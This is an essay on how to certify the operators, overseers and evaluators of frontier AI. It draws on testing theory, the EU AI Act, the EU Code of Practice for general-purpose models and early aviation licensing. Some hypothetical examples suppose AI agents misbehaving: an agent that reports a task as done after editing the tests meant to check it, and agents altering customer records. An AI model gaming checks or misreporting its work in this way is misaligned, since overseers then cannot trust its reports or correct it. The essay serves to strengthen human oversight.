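# Certifying the people who operate frontier AI before a body of expertise exists

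## How competence is normally certified, and why a new technology breaks the method

In certification of persons, an organisation examines someone and vouches that they can do a certain kind of work. It serves people who cannot judge this themselves, such as patients, who have no good way to tell a competent surgeon from an incompetent one. European guilds did something similar between the 1200s and the 1400s, though they cared more about controlling trade than about proving skill. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States now require a licence, covering about 30 percent of the country's workers.

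Certification could also extend to the people who operate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the software agents that run on them. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, already require organisations to put competent people in charge of certain AI systems. But the standard way of identifying competent people depends on having others whose competence everyone already accepts, and work with frontier AI is too new to have produced many of them.

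### The terms and the jobs

A licence is the legal permission a person needs to do certain work. A certificate is an organisation's statement that a person met its standard, and the law may or may not require one. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the third edition of international standard 17024 for bodies that certify people, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. In practice, licences and certificates can overlap. Raymond points out in a chapter on job analysis that radiologic technologists in the United States take a voluntary certification test that some states require for a licence.

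Privileges are narrower. A hospital permits a named clinician to perform named procedures on its premises, so a fully licensed surgeon may still not be allowed to do a particular operation there. Accreditation is approval of a training programme or a certifying body, not a person. IAS (2026), for instance, accredits bodies that certify people and requires them to follow the international standard.

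Three kinds of worker might need one of these credentials for frontier AI. An operator runs an AI system or directs its work in a real setting, like a bank engineer who has a team of AI agents rewrite the payments software. An overseer watches a system and corrects, overrides or stops it when necessary. At the same bank, this could be the person who monitors the agents and halts them if they start to alter customer records. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, for example by checking whether it can break into a simulated company network before the developer releases it. A good operator may well be a poor overseer, since getting useful work out of an agent is a different skill from noticing a rare action that it should not take.

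### From the job to the examination

Building an examination starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and the knowledge and skill each one needs. In a common version, a group of experts lists the tasks, and a representative sample of people in the occupation then rates each one on, for example, its importance or frequency. Margolis and colleagues argue that a list of separate tasks can miss the thinking that connects them. Some analysts therefore start from the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings in which they meet them. Either way, the information comes from people who already do the work.

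Experts in the occupation then turn the job analysis into a test. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual sequence. A specification fixes the content, the number of questions and their format. Subject-matter experts write the questions, and reviewers check each one for clarity, bias and fit with the job analysis. The developer then tries the questions out on people who resemble the eventual candidates, to learn how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

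A machine can score a multiple-choice test, but if candidates have to perform, say by handling a simulated emergency, somebody has to watch and judge. ISO/IEC define an examiner as a person competent to conduct and score an examination that calls for judgement of other people's competence. So here too the method needs people who can already recognise good work.

### Setting the pass mark

A test also needs a cut score, the mark that separates a pass from a fail. Licensing bodies most often set it with some version of the Angoff method. Each judge on a panel pictures a barely competent candidate and estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of all the judges' sums is the cut score.

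Suppose three experienced crane operators judge a test of five questions.

| Judge | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane operator A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Crane operator B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 3.45 |
| Crane operator C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 |

The three judges' sums add up to 10.55, an average of about 3.52. Scores are whole numbers, so a pass takes four right answers out of five. The pass mark would still be four if any one judge were left out, because the average of the other two would lie between 3.475 and 3.55.

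Suppose a regulator wants a test for overseers of AI agents, and invites a software engineer, a former air traffic controller and an academic who studies machine learning. In question 3, an agent reports a task as finished, but its log shows that it edited the tests meant to check its work. The candidate must say what the overseer should do first. The engineer thinks any competent overseer would know. The controller doubts it, having seen tired people miss plainer warnings. None of the three has watched a barely competent overseer of AI agents at work.

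| Judge | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.60 |
| Air traffic controller | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Academic | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3.95 |

The sums again add up to 10.55, so the cut score is still 3.52 and a pass still takes four right answers. Without the controller, the cut score rises to 4.275, so a candidate must answer every question correctly. Without the engineer, it falls to 2.975, and three right answers are enough. Whether a candidate with three or four right answers passes therefore depends on whom the regulator invites.

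A careful testing body would notice this. Its statisticians would calculate a standard error for the cut score, which is roughly how far that score would move if a fresh panel did the exercise. Here it is 0.78 of a mark for the AI panel and 0.04 for the crane operators, though these numbers are crude because there were only three judges each. The body could then let the judges practise, show them how many candidates would fail at their proposed mark, and collect a second round of estimates. The estimates would probably move closer together, but judges can agree closely about a kind of person none of them has met.

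Specialists in testing have argued since the 1970s over whether all cut scores are arbitrary. The usual defence, which Margolis and colleagues repeat, is that an arbitrary cut score need not be capricious. No statistic can settle how much knowledge is enough, but a methodical panel can still tie the score to what the job demands. That defence depends heavily on who sits on the panel. One recommendation is to give equal places to experienced practitioners, recently licensed practitioners and educators, but there are no recently licensed practitioners in the oversight of AI agents.

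A weak panel also makes it easier for other pressures to influence the cut score. Research on licensing tests found that cut scores often fell when a profession was short of people, even though the profession's own testing standards prohibit this. A regulator in a hurry to staff AI oversight would face the same temptation, and would have no settled understanding of competence to help resist it.

### Checking the test against later work

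Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it, so a test can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a code published jointly by three American professional associations, calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A test for AI overseers has to support the conclusion that the candidate will oversee safely. A high mark on a written exam about machine learning supports the conclusion that the candidate knows some machine learning, but not that they will oversee safely.

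Tests can fail in two broad ways. They can leave out something the job needs, or they can measure something unrelated to the candidate's competence. Tests for AI operators are prone to an unusual form of the second fault. Candidates have to work with an AI system during the test, because that is the job, and a strong model may let a weak candidate pass. Medical examiners have met a milder form of this problem with reference works, which give much less help than a frontier model. Margolis and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which physicians could consult an electronic reference work during a timed test of clinical judgement. The reference did not change what the test measured, but the researchers suspected that without a time limit the test might measure the ability to look things up, and that a person with no medical training might pass.

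The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the reasoning from a test to a licence into four inferences: that the scoring is right, that the result would hold for other questions of the same kind, that success on the test carries over to real work, and that granting the licence is a reasonable use of the result. Testing bodies are good at scoring and at sampling questions, but they find the inference from the test to real work much harder to support.

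The best support would be evidence that people who pass go on to perform competently and that people who fail do not. Nobody can collect this evidence for a licence, because those who fail never practise. Voluntary certificates do allow the comparison, and researchers have made it many times in American medicine. One study in Margolis's chapter found that board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. Another found mortality 19 percent lower among heart attack patients whose internist or cardiologist was certified. These are correlations, and certified doctors may differ from uncertified ones in ways that no examination measures. The evidence is still respectable, but it depends on two things that AI oversight does not obviously have: a long record of people doing the job and an agreed outcome to measure.

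### The circular argument

Put together, the steps suggest an argument against certifying anybody for frontier AI work by the usual method:

1. Every step of the method needs recognised experts.
2. People gain recognition as experts through an established practice.
3. No established practice of work with frontier AI exists yet.
4. Therefore the method cannot certify people for that work now.

The conclusion applies to only one method of judging competence, and another might still work. Each premise is also weaker than it looks.

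The job survey, the writing of questions and the Angoff panel all need recognised experts, but a practical test with a plain result needs them much less. If an assessor plants a fault in an agent's work and the candidate either stops the agent in time or does not, almost anyone can keep score, and the test hardly needs an examiner in the standard's sense. The *Validity* chapter also allows for a list of tasks that analysts compile partly by watching people work. A practical test still needs experts to choose which faults to plant and to judge how well those faults represent the ones that will matter.

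Recognition cannot always come from an established practice, or no profession would ever have started. Each of those 1,100 licensed occupations must have had a first generation whom nobody had examined. The guild masters, for example, recognised themselves. It usually helped that people had practised the trade for years before anyone wrote an examination for it, and that their customers had formed a view of who was good. With frontier AI, the demand for a credential has come before those years of practice.

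Recognition can also come from a neighbouring field, as it did for the air traffic controller on the imaginary panel. Kane has suggested that judges who lack the expertise for some questions should rate only the ones they are qualified to address. The controller could then judge questions about fatigue and attention, and the engineer questions about software. This would help with much of the test, but no one would be qualified to judge the questions peculiar to AI agents, such as the one about the edited tests, and those questions made a new credential seem necessary.

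The claim that no practice exists is factually the weakest premise. Many people direct AI agents every working day, and a regulator could send them a job survey tomorrow. Their replies would show what operators do, but would be much poorer evidence of what operators should do, because nobody has established which of them do it well. Evaluators pose a separate problem, since few people test models for dangerous abilities. According to Margolis and colleagues, certification programs with fewer than 50 candidates a year already struggle to estimate how hard their questions are.

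Existing practice also changes faster than certification does. Margolis's chapter suggests repeating a job analysis about every seven to ten years, and the transition policy that IAS published in August 2026 gives certifying bodies 36 months to move to the new edition of the international standard. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months. The licensing examination for American architects offers a partial remedy. It once made candidates work in a simplified design program, but the examiners replaced those exercises with questions that depend less on any particular software, partly because practice had changed. A test for AI overseers could likewise concentrate on skills that should still be useful when a model is replaced, such as checking an agent's report against its log, though how much of the skill would carry over is an open question.

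The argument holds only in a more modest form. Some people have experience with frontier AI, and there are ways to manage with fewer experts, but nobody has shown that the experienced people are experts.

### When experience becomes expertise

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave a well-known account of when experience deserves trust in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement and Klein had studied professionals who judge well under pressure, and they worked together to find where each of them was right. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough for its cues to predict what happens next, and a person who has had the opportunity to learn those regularities through practice with feedback. They also warned that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, so asking who feels qualified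 is a poor way to pick a panel.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but they can learn because the better play wins more often over time. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein gave picking individual stocks as an example of an environment that lacks this regularity, and he put most corporate decisions somewhere in between.

Work with frontier models also seems to fall in between, though where it falls depends on the job. An operator who directs coding agents comes closest to meeting both conditions. The program runs or crashes, often within minutes, and the operator can try again dozens of times a day. The same operator might ask for a long research memo and never discover that a key figure in it was wrong. The work is also only partly regular. A frequent user can learn a given model's patterns, but the next version may behave differently,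 and intuitions about when to trust the old model could then do harm.

Overseers get even less feedback. If serious failures are as rare as we hope, an overseer may go months without seeing one. If an overseer approves a harmful action and nobody traces the harm, the overseer doesn't learn of the mistake and grows more confident anyway. Similarly, an evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous will learn of the mistake only if someone else later gets the model to do it. An employer could supply some of the missing feedback by planting known failures for overseers and evaluators to find, but whether this kind of training works needs to be tested.

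This judgement is based on what the jobs involve, and measurements could overturn it. If it is roughly right, an experienced coding operator could plausibly serve on an Angoff panel today, at least for questions about coding. The case for including an overseer with the same number of years in the job is much weaker.

Regulators who cannot wait for better panels have six broad options. The pioneers of the technology could set a practical test and qualify whoever passes it. A state agency could have experts from neighbouring fields write and conduct an examination. Trainers could analyse the job closely, build a course from the analysis, and qualify the people who master each task in it. Institutions could have newcomers practise under supervision and widen their privileges in stages as their record grows. AI developers, who know their own systems best, could qualify the people who use them.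 Or the state could license the organisation and let it choose its staff, or license nobody until more is known.

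## What the law now asks of people who deploy, oversee or test AI

The European Union and the United States already have rules about the competence of people who work with AI. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its Articles 14 and 26 deal with overseers, and Article 4 deals with everyone who uses AI at work. A voluntary code under the Act covers evaluators of the most capable models. The United States has a memorandum for federal agencies and voluntary commitments by AI companies.

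### Overseers under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their use. Systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and several other sensitive purposes can count as high-risk, and so can AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively.

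Suppose a bank uses a high-risk system to score loan applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable the bank's overseer to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed;
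- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what a low score means and what it doesn't;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls this a capability standard, meaning that a human's presence is not enough if that person could not override the output. The list is quite a good rough outline of an overseer's job, though the item on automation bias is undemanding, since a person can be fully aware of the bias and still give in to it. A larger limitation is that the duty rests on the provider. If the loan system has a clear display and a working stop button, the provider has probably done its part, even if the person at the bank never looks at the display.

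The bank, as the deployer, chooses that person. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The Act does not define how much competence is necessary, and it sets no syllabus, minimum training hours or examination. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

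The strictest staffing rule in either article applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. They too must have the necessary competence, training and authority, which the Act again does not define. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration and border authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

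McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the duty. The enforcement complaint is slightly overstated, because national authorities will supervise most deployers, but it is much less clear what an inspector would ask to see. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that assume pointing to an organisation chart is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the people responsible for oversight are good at it.

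The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI, including those in Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

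A company that lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling it without new obligations until its design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for products built on frontier models, which change often. Whether a new model inside an old product counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case.

Much work with frontier AI falls outside the Act's high-risk list. A bank engineer whose agents rewrite the payments software, for example, is probably not using a high-risk system. Article 4 is therefore likely to be the Act's only competence requirement for the engineer and for the colleague who oversees those agents.

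### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer of AI systems, whatever the risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original wording, which DATUREX's *Art. 4 AI Act* reproduces, required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Since 27 July 2026, companies have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

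The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, went further. It would have removed the duty on companies and had the Commission and the member states encourage literacy instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The EU's data protection board and its data protection supervisor responded that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They wanted any new duty on governments to come on top of the companies' duty, according to dataprotection.ro, the Romanian data protection authority's site. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected the deletion and proposed the softer duty that became law, which makes companies responsible for making an effort but no longer for the result.

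The European Union made the change because, according to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. A stronger argument, which is not in the preamble, is that nobody could have shown whether a company met the old standard. To prove that its staff's AI literacy was sufficient, a firm of 30 people who use a chatbot to draft letters to customers would have needed a definition of "sufficient" for that work, a test to measure it and a defensible pass mark. In practice, the firm would probably have bought an online course and filed the certificates, and an inspector would have had no better measure for disputing them. On this view, the change only brings the law into line with what companies could do anyway.

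The objection to the change is that effort is easy to document and may have little to do with competence. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, meaning that a company assigned someone and trained them, and calls procedure "a poor proxy". Bauer was writing about Article 14, but the point applies at least as well to Article 4. Bauer's evidence is an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance, though their professional training would presumably have satisfied anyone who checked their records.

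However, this objection also applies to the old Article 4. Before July 2026, an inspector who could see only procedure would have looked at the same course certificates. The change matters in narrower cases, such as when an inspector happens to meet an employee who believes that the chatbot never makes mistakes. Under the old wording, that belief was some evidence that the company had failed in its duty. The company can now answer that it ran a course and never had to guarantee what any one person learned.

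In Germany, an individual's ignorance may still matter. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that companies need no external certificate, standardised course or AI officer. But it warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and it advises companies to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part. Such records would help a company defend itself after an accident, but would be less useful for identifying the people likely to cause one.

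The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also reads the new article as requiring documented training but not certification of individual competence. It adds that Article 26 still sets a more specific requirement for deployers of high-risk systems, so relaxing the literacy requirement did not weaken the rule for official overseers.

### Evaluators of the most capable models

The AI Act separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They may show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

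Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Appendix 3.4 concerns the teams that test for such risks. Each team should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, and the appendix gives these "indicative qualifications":

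1. a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering, relevant to the risk;
2. having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
3. three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk or, if that field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

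These requirements are loose. They apply to the team rather than to each member, and they are only indicative, so a developer could hire people who meet none of them and still argue that those people are good evaluators. Having designed a widely used evaluation is probably the best evidence on the list, because other evaluators have at least examined the work and found it worth using. A PhD in virology shows knowledge of viruses, but not skill at drawing out what a model can do in virology. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, evaluators are expected to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about.

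The clause on nascent fields lets developers draw on expertise from another field when a field is too young to have its own. This should work well when the two fields are closely related. A penetration tester, who breaks into companies' networks with their permission, already knows a lot about the damage a model could do there. No field is as obviously related to loss of control. One developer might propose a machine learning researcher and another a fraud investigator, and Appendix 3.4 gives no way to decide whose knowledge is directly transferable. It also doesn't define when a field stops being nascent.

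The appendix is more specific about resources. Teams should have adequate computing budgets, access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough time (for example, 20 business days for most evaluations). Anyone judging evaluators by their results would have to account for differences in resources, because a good team with three days and restricted access may well find less than a mediocre team with a month.

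Under Appendix 3.5, developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have proper information security and, if they need confidential information, agree to protect it. These requirements include no allowance for nascent fields, so someone from a neighbouring field could join a developer's own team sooner than they could qualify as an external evaluator.

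A developer that cannot find an adequate external evaluator may go ahead without an external evaluation. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Suppose a developer will not release a model that completes half the steps of a simulated attack, and its own team measures 45 percent. If an external team also measures about 45 percent, the developer might reasonably accept the narrow margin. Without that second measurement, it has to consider that better evaluators might have measured 55 percent.

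Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be. The developer is also the first to judge who is adequately qualified, and it avoids both a delay and outside scrutiny if its search fails. Even so, the fallback seems better than a rule that pushes developers to call somebody qualified because they need someone to name in the report.

Industry objected to such qualifications while the Code was still a draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that requiring a credential such as a PhD favours one type of assessor, when there is no standard for measuring assessors' readiness and no evidence that the credential makes a difference. It added that in large organisations one team may devise an evaluation and another run it, so no single profile fits both. It also said the Code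 should encourage external evaluation but not require it, because there were few expert external assessors and the science was young.

The final Code partly addresses this by calling the qualifications indicative and accepting equivalent experience. The submission has a good point about the lack of evidence. A PhD may well help, but finding out would require comparing evaluators with and without one on the same models. The submission's remedy is harder to accept, because keeping the criteria for internal teams optional until verifiable standards exist would let developers staff their evaluations as they liked in the meantime. Proposals to accredit evaluators might create such standards.

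### The American rules

In a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the White House's budget office (OMB) directs US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose deployment by agencies could have significant impacts. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists medical diagnostics and biometric identification among the examples. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must publicly disclose any waivers they grant. The memorandum appears to still be in force, and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks AI rules, treated it as current in May 2026.

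Its demands on people are brief. National Law Review lists AI training as one of the ways agencies must ensure adequate human oversight, and says agencies must pause or stop any high-impact use that falls short of the minimum practices. FairNow, a compliance vendor, describes the requirement as "adequate human training and assessment for AI operators". None of the EU provisions above requires anyone to assess the individual overseer. But "assessment" could mean half a day of checking simulated benefit claims for hidden errors, or ten multiple-choice questions at the end of a video.

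Reuters reported in December that six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what good controls look like. Few people are likely to have much experience of auditing a frontier developer.

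### What would show that a person falls short

One way to compare these rules is by the evidence that would show a person does not meet them. The accord is too new to include.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | What could show that they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk systems | Inability to interpret, override or stop the system, although the provider only has to make these things possible |
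| Article 26 | Overseers of high-risk systems | Missing training or authority, or too little competence, with no threshold given |
| Article 4 | Anyone who operates or uses AI for a company | No particular level of literacy, since the company need not guarantee one |
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluation teams | No relevant degree, publications, evaluation method or work, and nothing equivalent |
| Appendix 3.5 | External evaluators | No experience of evaluating models, or poor information security |
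| M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI in federal agencies | A failed assessment, if the agency sets a pass mark |

An inspector could settle some of these questions quickly. If the bank's overseer needs a manager's permission to stop the loan system, the overseer lacks authority, and a single email may prove it. Missing training or experience also tends to show up in the files. Competence is much harder to disprove. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic system logs under their control for at least six months, and those logs might show that the overseer approved all 4,000 of the system's refusals. That could mean the overseer was not paying attention or that the system was right every time.

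Even a proven mistake is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose competent overseers miss one serious error in ten, poor overseers miss half, and one overseer in ten is poor. If an overseer misses a serious error, the probability that this person is poor is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36.

So the overseer is still more likely to be competent than not. If they also miss the next serious error, the probability that they are not competent rises to 0.74, and after a third miss in a row it reaches 0.93, assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. But an overseer might work for years before meeting three serious errors. An inspector would also need real rates in place of these invented ones, and Article 26 does not specify what share of errors an overseer with "the necessary competence" should catch.

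A deployer could learn more in a month by planting known errors. The bank might add 20 fictitious applications with plainly wrong scores to the overseer's queue. An overseer who caught only four of them would struggle to show the necessary competence, whatever certificates the bank had on file. Articles 14 and 26 permit such a drill but do not require it.

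## Early aviation: a practical test set by the pioneers, then by the state

A bank that plants false applications in an overseer's queue is setting a practical test, which doesn't require it to decide first what the overseer ought to know. The people who certified the first aeroplane pilots took a similar approach. In 1910 nobody could have written a good syllabus for flying, because aviators still disagreed about how best to control an aircraft, but observers on the ground could see whether a candidate flew round the course and landed safely.

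The practical test reflects the view that when nobody can say which knowledge matters, people who can already do the task should watch candidates do it and judge them. This position is strong because knowledge that matters should show in a candidate's flying, and a candidate who lacks some fashionable theory loses nothing. A written examination in 1910 would partly have tested whether candidates shared the examiners' theories, including the wrong ones.

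The approach also avoids much of the circular argument, because almost anyone can measure how far from the mark an aeroplane stopped. The first aviators had already flown in front of crowds, so they needed no institution to vouch for them.

### The aero clubs

Aero clubs issued the first pilots' certificates. These were private associations, and those in France and Britain already certified balloonists or had started as ballooning clubs. The French club announced its test in January 1909. Candidates had to fly three closed circuits of at least a kilometre, without a passenger, on different days within a month, according to a *Flight* magazine report quoted by Waterbird, a site about an early British seaplane.

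The first people to receive pilot certificates did not have to take a test. On 1 January 1910 the French club gave certificates to 16 established aviators without an examination, according to IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute. They included Wilbur Wright, who had been flying powered aeroplanes since 1903, and Louis Blériot. *1910 Aviators Certificates* (Grace's Guide) records that Britain's Royal Aero Club gave its first four certificates to established pilots before it had agreed on any test. The Aero Club of America also began by certifying well-known fliers, including both Wright brothers. Later applicants had to pass a flight test, according to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*.

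These exemptions were reasonable. Wilbur Wright didn't need to prove his skill by flying round a field, because thousands of people had already watched him do harder things. Frontier AI has no close equivalent of the public flight, since people can't tell from impressive software how many of the agents' bad actions its operator missed.

Under the British rules of March 1910, which Grace's Guide reproduces, everyone else had to make three flights of three miles each round a circular course without touching the ground. At the end of each flight, the candidate stopped the engine in the air and landed within 150 yards of a spot chosen beforehand. Club officials had to vouch for every flight. The committee could also require candidates to show first that they could fly 500 yards and glide down with the engine off, presumably to reduce crashes during the test.

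The club tightened its test within a year, as flying improved. The RAF Museum's *Royal Aero Club Aviator's Certificate* describes the rules published in February 1911, which required two flights of at least five kilometres in figures of eight round two posts, so the candidate had to turn both left and right. The candidate also had to reach a height of 50 metres and stop within 50 metres of the chosen point, about a third of the distance allowed the year before.

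Besides the flying test, the 1910 rules gave the club's committee wide discretion. It could waive any requirement in special cases and refuse or withdraw a certificate without giving reasons, and there was no appeal. This allowed the club to recognise an obviously good pilot who did not fit the rules. It would also have allowed the club to favour its friends, and a rejected candidate could not have proved it. A modern regulator could copy the flying test much more easily than the committee's discretion.

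The ordinary test left out most of the dangers that could kill a pilot on a journey. Candidates flew in daylight over a short course they could see in full, and did not have to navigate across country, carry passengers or fly in bad weather. The club knew about some of these omissions, because it also offered a harder special certificate. According to Grace's Guide, this certificate required a pilot to fly round a point at least 50 miles away and return, having learned its location only an hour before the planned start. The pilot also had to climb at least 1,000 feet, and glide down from at least 500 feet with the engine cut off.

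In this period a certificate let pilots enter the club's contests and displays, but the law usually did not require one to fly. In September 1910 the British club warned that anyone who flew in a public exhibition without a certificate might have to wait longer to get one. Many early American fliers never bothered to get one, according to DOM Magazine's *The U.S. Army's First Aviators*.

### From club certificate to federal licence

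The United States had no compulsory federal licence until 1927, by which time airlines and mail carriers wanted one. FAA (2012), a short history by the Federal Aviation Administration, says industry leaders urged the government to act because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential otherwise. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, investigate accidents, and set up airways and aids to navigation. A new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce did most of this work.

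The Branch issued its first regulations on 31 December 1926. FAA's *The First U.S. Federal Pilot License* describes the licence classes. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence, as did anyone who flew a licensed aircraft. Pilot licences were either private or commercial, and commercial pilots were classed as transport or industrial. Mechanics who repaired aircraft used in air commerce also needed licences. According to *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011), an aircraft used only for pleasure needed no licence, even if it crossed state lines. The government therefore began by regulating the flying that carried other people and their goods.

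The Branch could not test all at once the pilots who were already flying, and grounding them would have stopped the air mail. It gave them until 1 March 1927 to apply, which it later extended to 1 May, and failure to apply carried a $500 fine. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* adds that those who applied on time could carry on as before until 1 July while the Branch considered their applications. A regulator of AI overseers could likewise set a deadline for applications and let applicants keep working during the review, and would at least learn who the overseers are.

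Seventeen years after the first club certificates, the flying test still resembled the clubs' test. In the private licence test that Parks describes, the pilot flew five gentle and three steep figure-eight turns, came down in a spiral from 2,000 feet with the engine throttled back, and landed within 200 feet of a line that the examiner chose. This was slightly less exacting than the clubs' limit of 50 metres (164 feet). The main additions concerned the pilot's record and health. Applicants needed ten hours of solo flying, two of them in the previous 60 days, and licensed pilots had to keep a logbook. Applicants also had to see a doctor, and the Branch had named its first 57 medical examiners by the end of February 1927. Medicine was an old profession, so there were plenty of recognised experts for this part of the system.

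### The first inspectors

The pilots who examined other pilots were harder to find. The Branch hired its first inspector, Ralph Lockwood, on 6 December 1926. According to FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, he joined the Canadian flying corps in 1915, served in the Royal Air Force and the US Army's air service, and after the war tested aircraft for the Army as a civilian near Dayton, Ohio, where he set several speed records.

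Lockwood inspected and flew a new Stinson Detroiter the day after he was hired, more than three weeks before any federal safety regulations existed. He must have relied on his own judgement of what made an aircraft sound. He also helped draft the regulations, and in 1927 he received federal pilot licence number 3 under them. Licence number 1 went to William MacCracken, who headed the Branch and had helped write the Act, and number 2 went to his deputy, Clarence Young.

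MacCracken had first offered licence number 1 to Orville Wright, with no fee to pay and no test to take. Wright turned the offer down. He had given up flying, and he saw no need for a government document to prove that he had flown before anyone else. MacCracken meant the licence as an honour, but Wright was right to decline it, because a licence is supposed to show that someone can do the work now. A pioneer who has stopped doing the work may no longer be able to do it. Frontier AI models change so often that pioneers in that field could lose the ability much sooner.

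The Branch avoided the circular argument by hiring people whose skill other institutions had already tested. Lockwood had more than ten years of flying experience from the war and the Army, and many other pilots had wartime experience. Even so, the Branch hired only 15 inspectors in the fiscal year that ended in June 1927, and hoped to have 50 a year later. The US Atomic Energy Commission later modeled its licensing of reactor operators on pilot licensing, although it had far fewer experienced people to draw on.

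Because the pool of experts was small, the regulator also drew on people with ties to the industry. MacCracken had been general counsel of a company that carried air mail, and Lockwood left in 1929 to work for an aircraft manufacturer. These ties don't show that either man was biased. But almost everyone who understood aviation in 1926 had worked for the armed forces or the industry, so a regulator that insisted on complete independence would have had to hire people who could not fly. AI regulators will probably face the same choice between independence and expertise.

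### What accident records could show

The obvious way to judge the clubs and the Branch is by whether their pilots crashed less. The Grace's Guide list allows a rough check on the clubs. It shows that at least seven of the 45 people who received British certificates in 1910 were dead by the end of 1913. The list doesn't give causes of death, but several of the seven, including Charles Rolls, Cecil Grace and Samuel Cody, died while flying. Rolls and Grace were among the four who had not needed to take a test.

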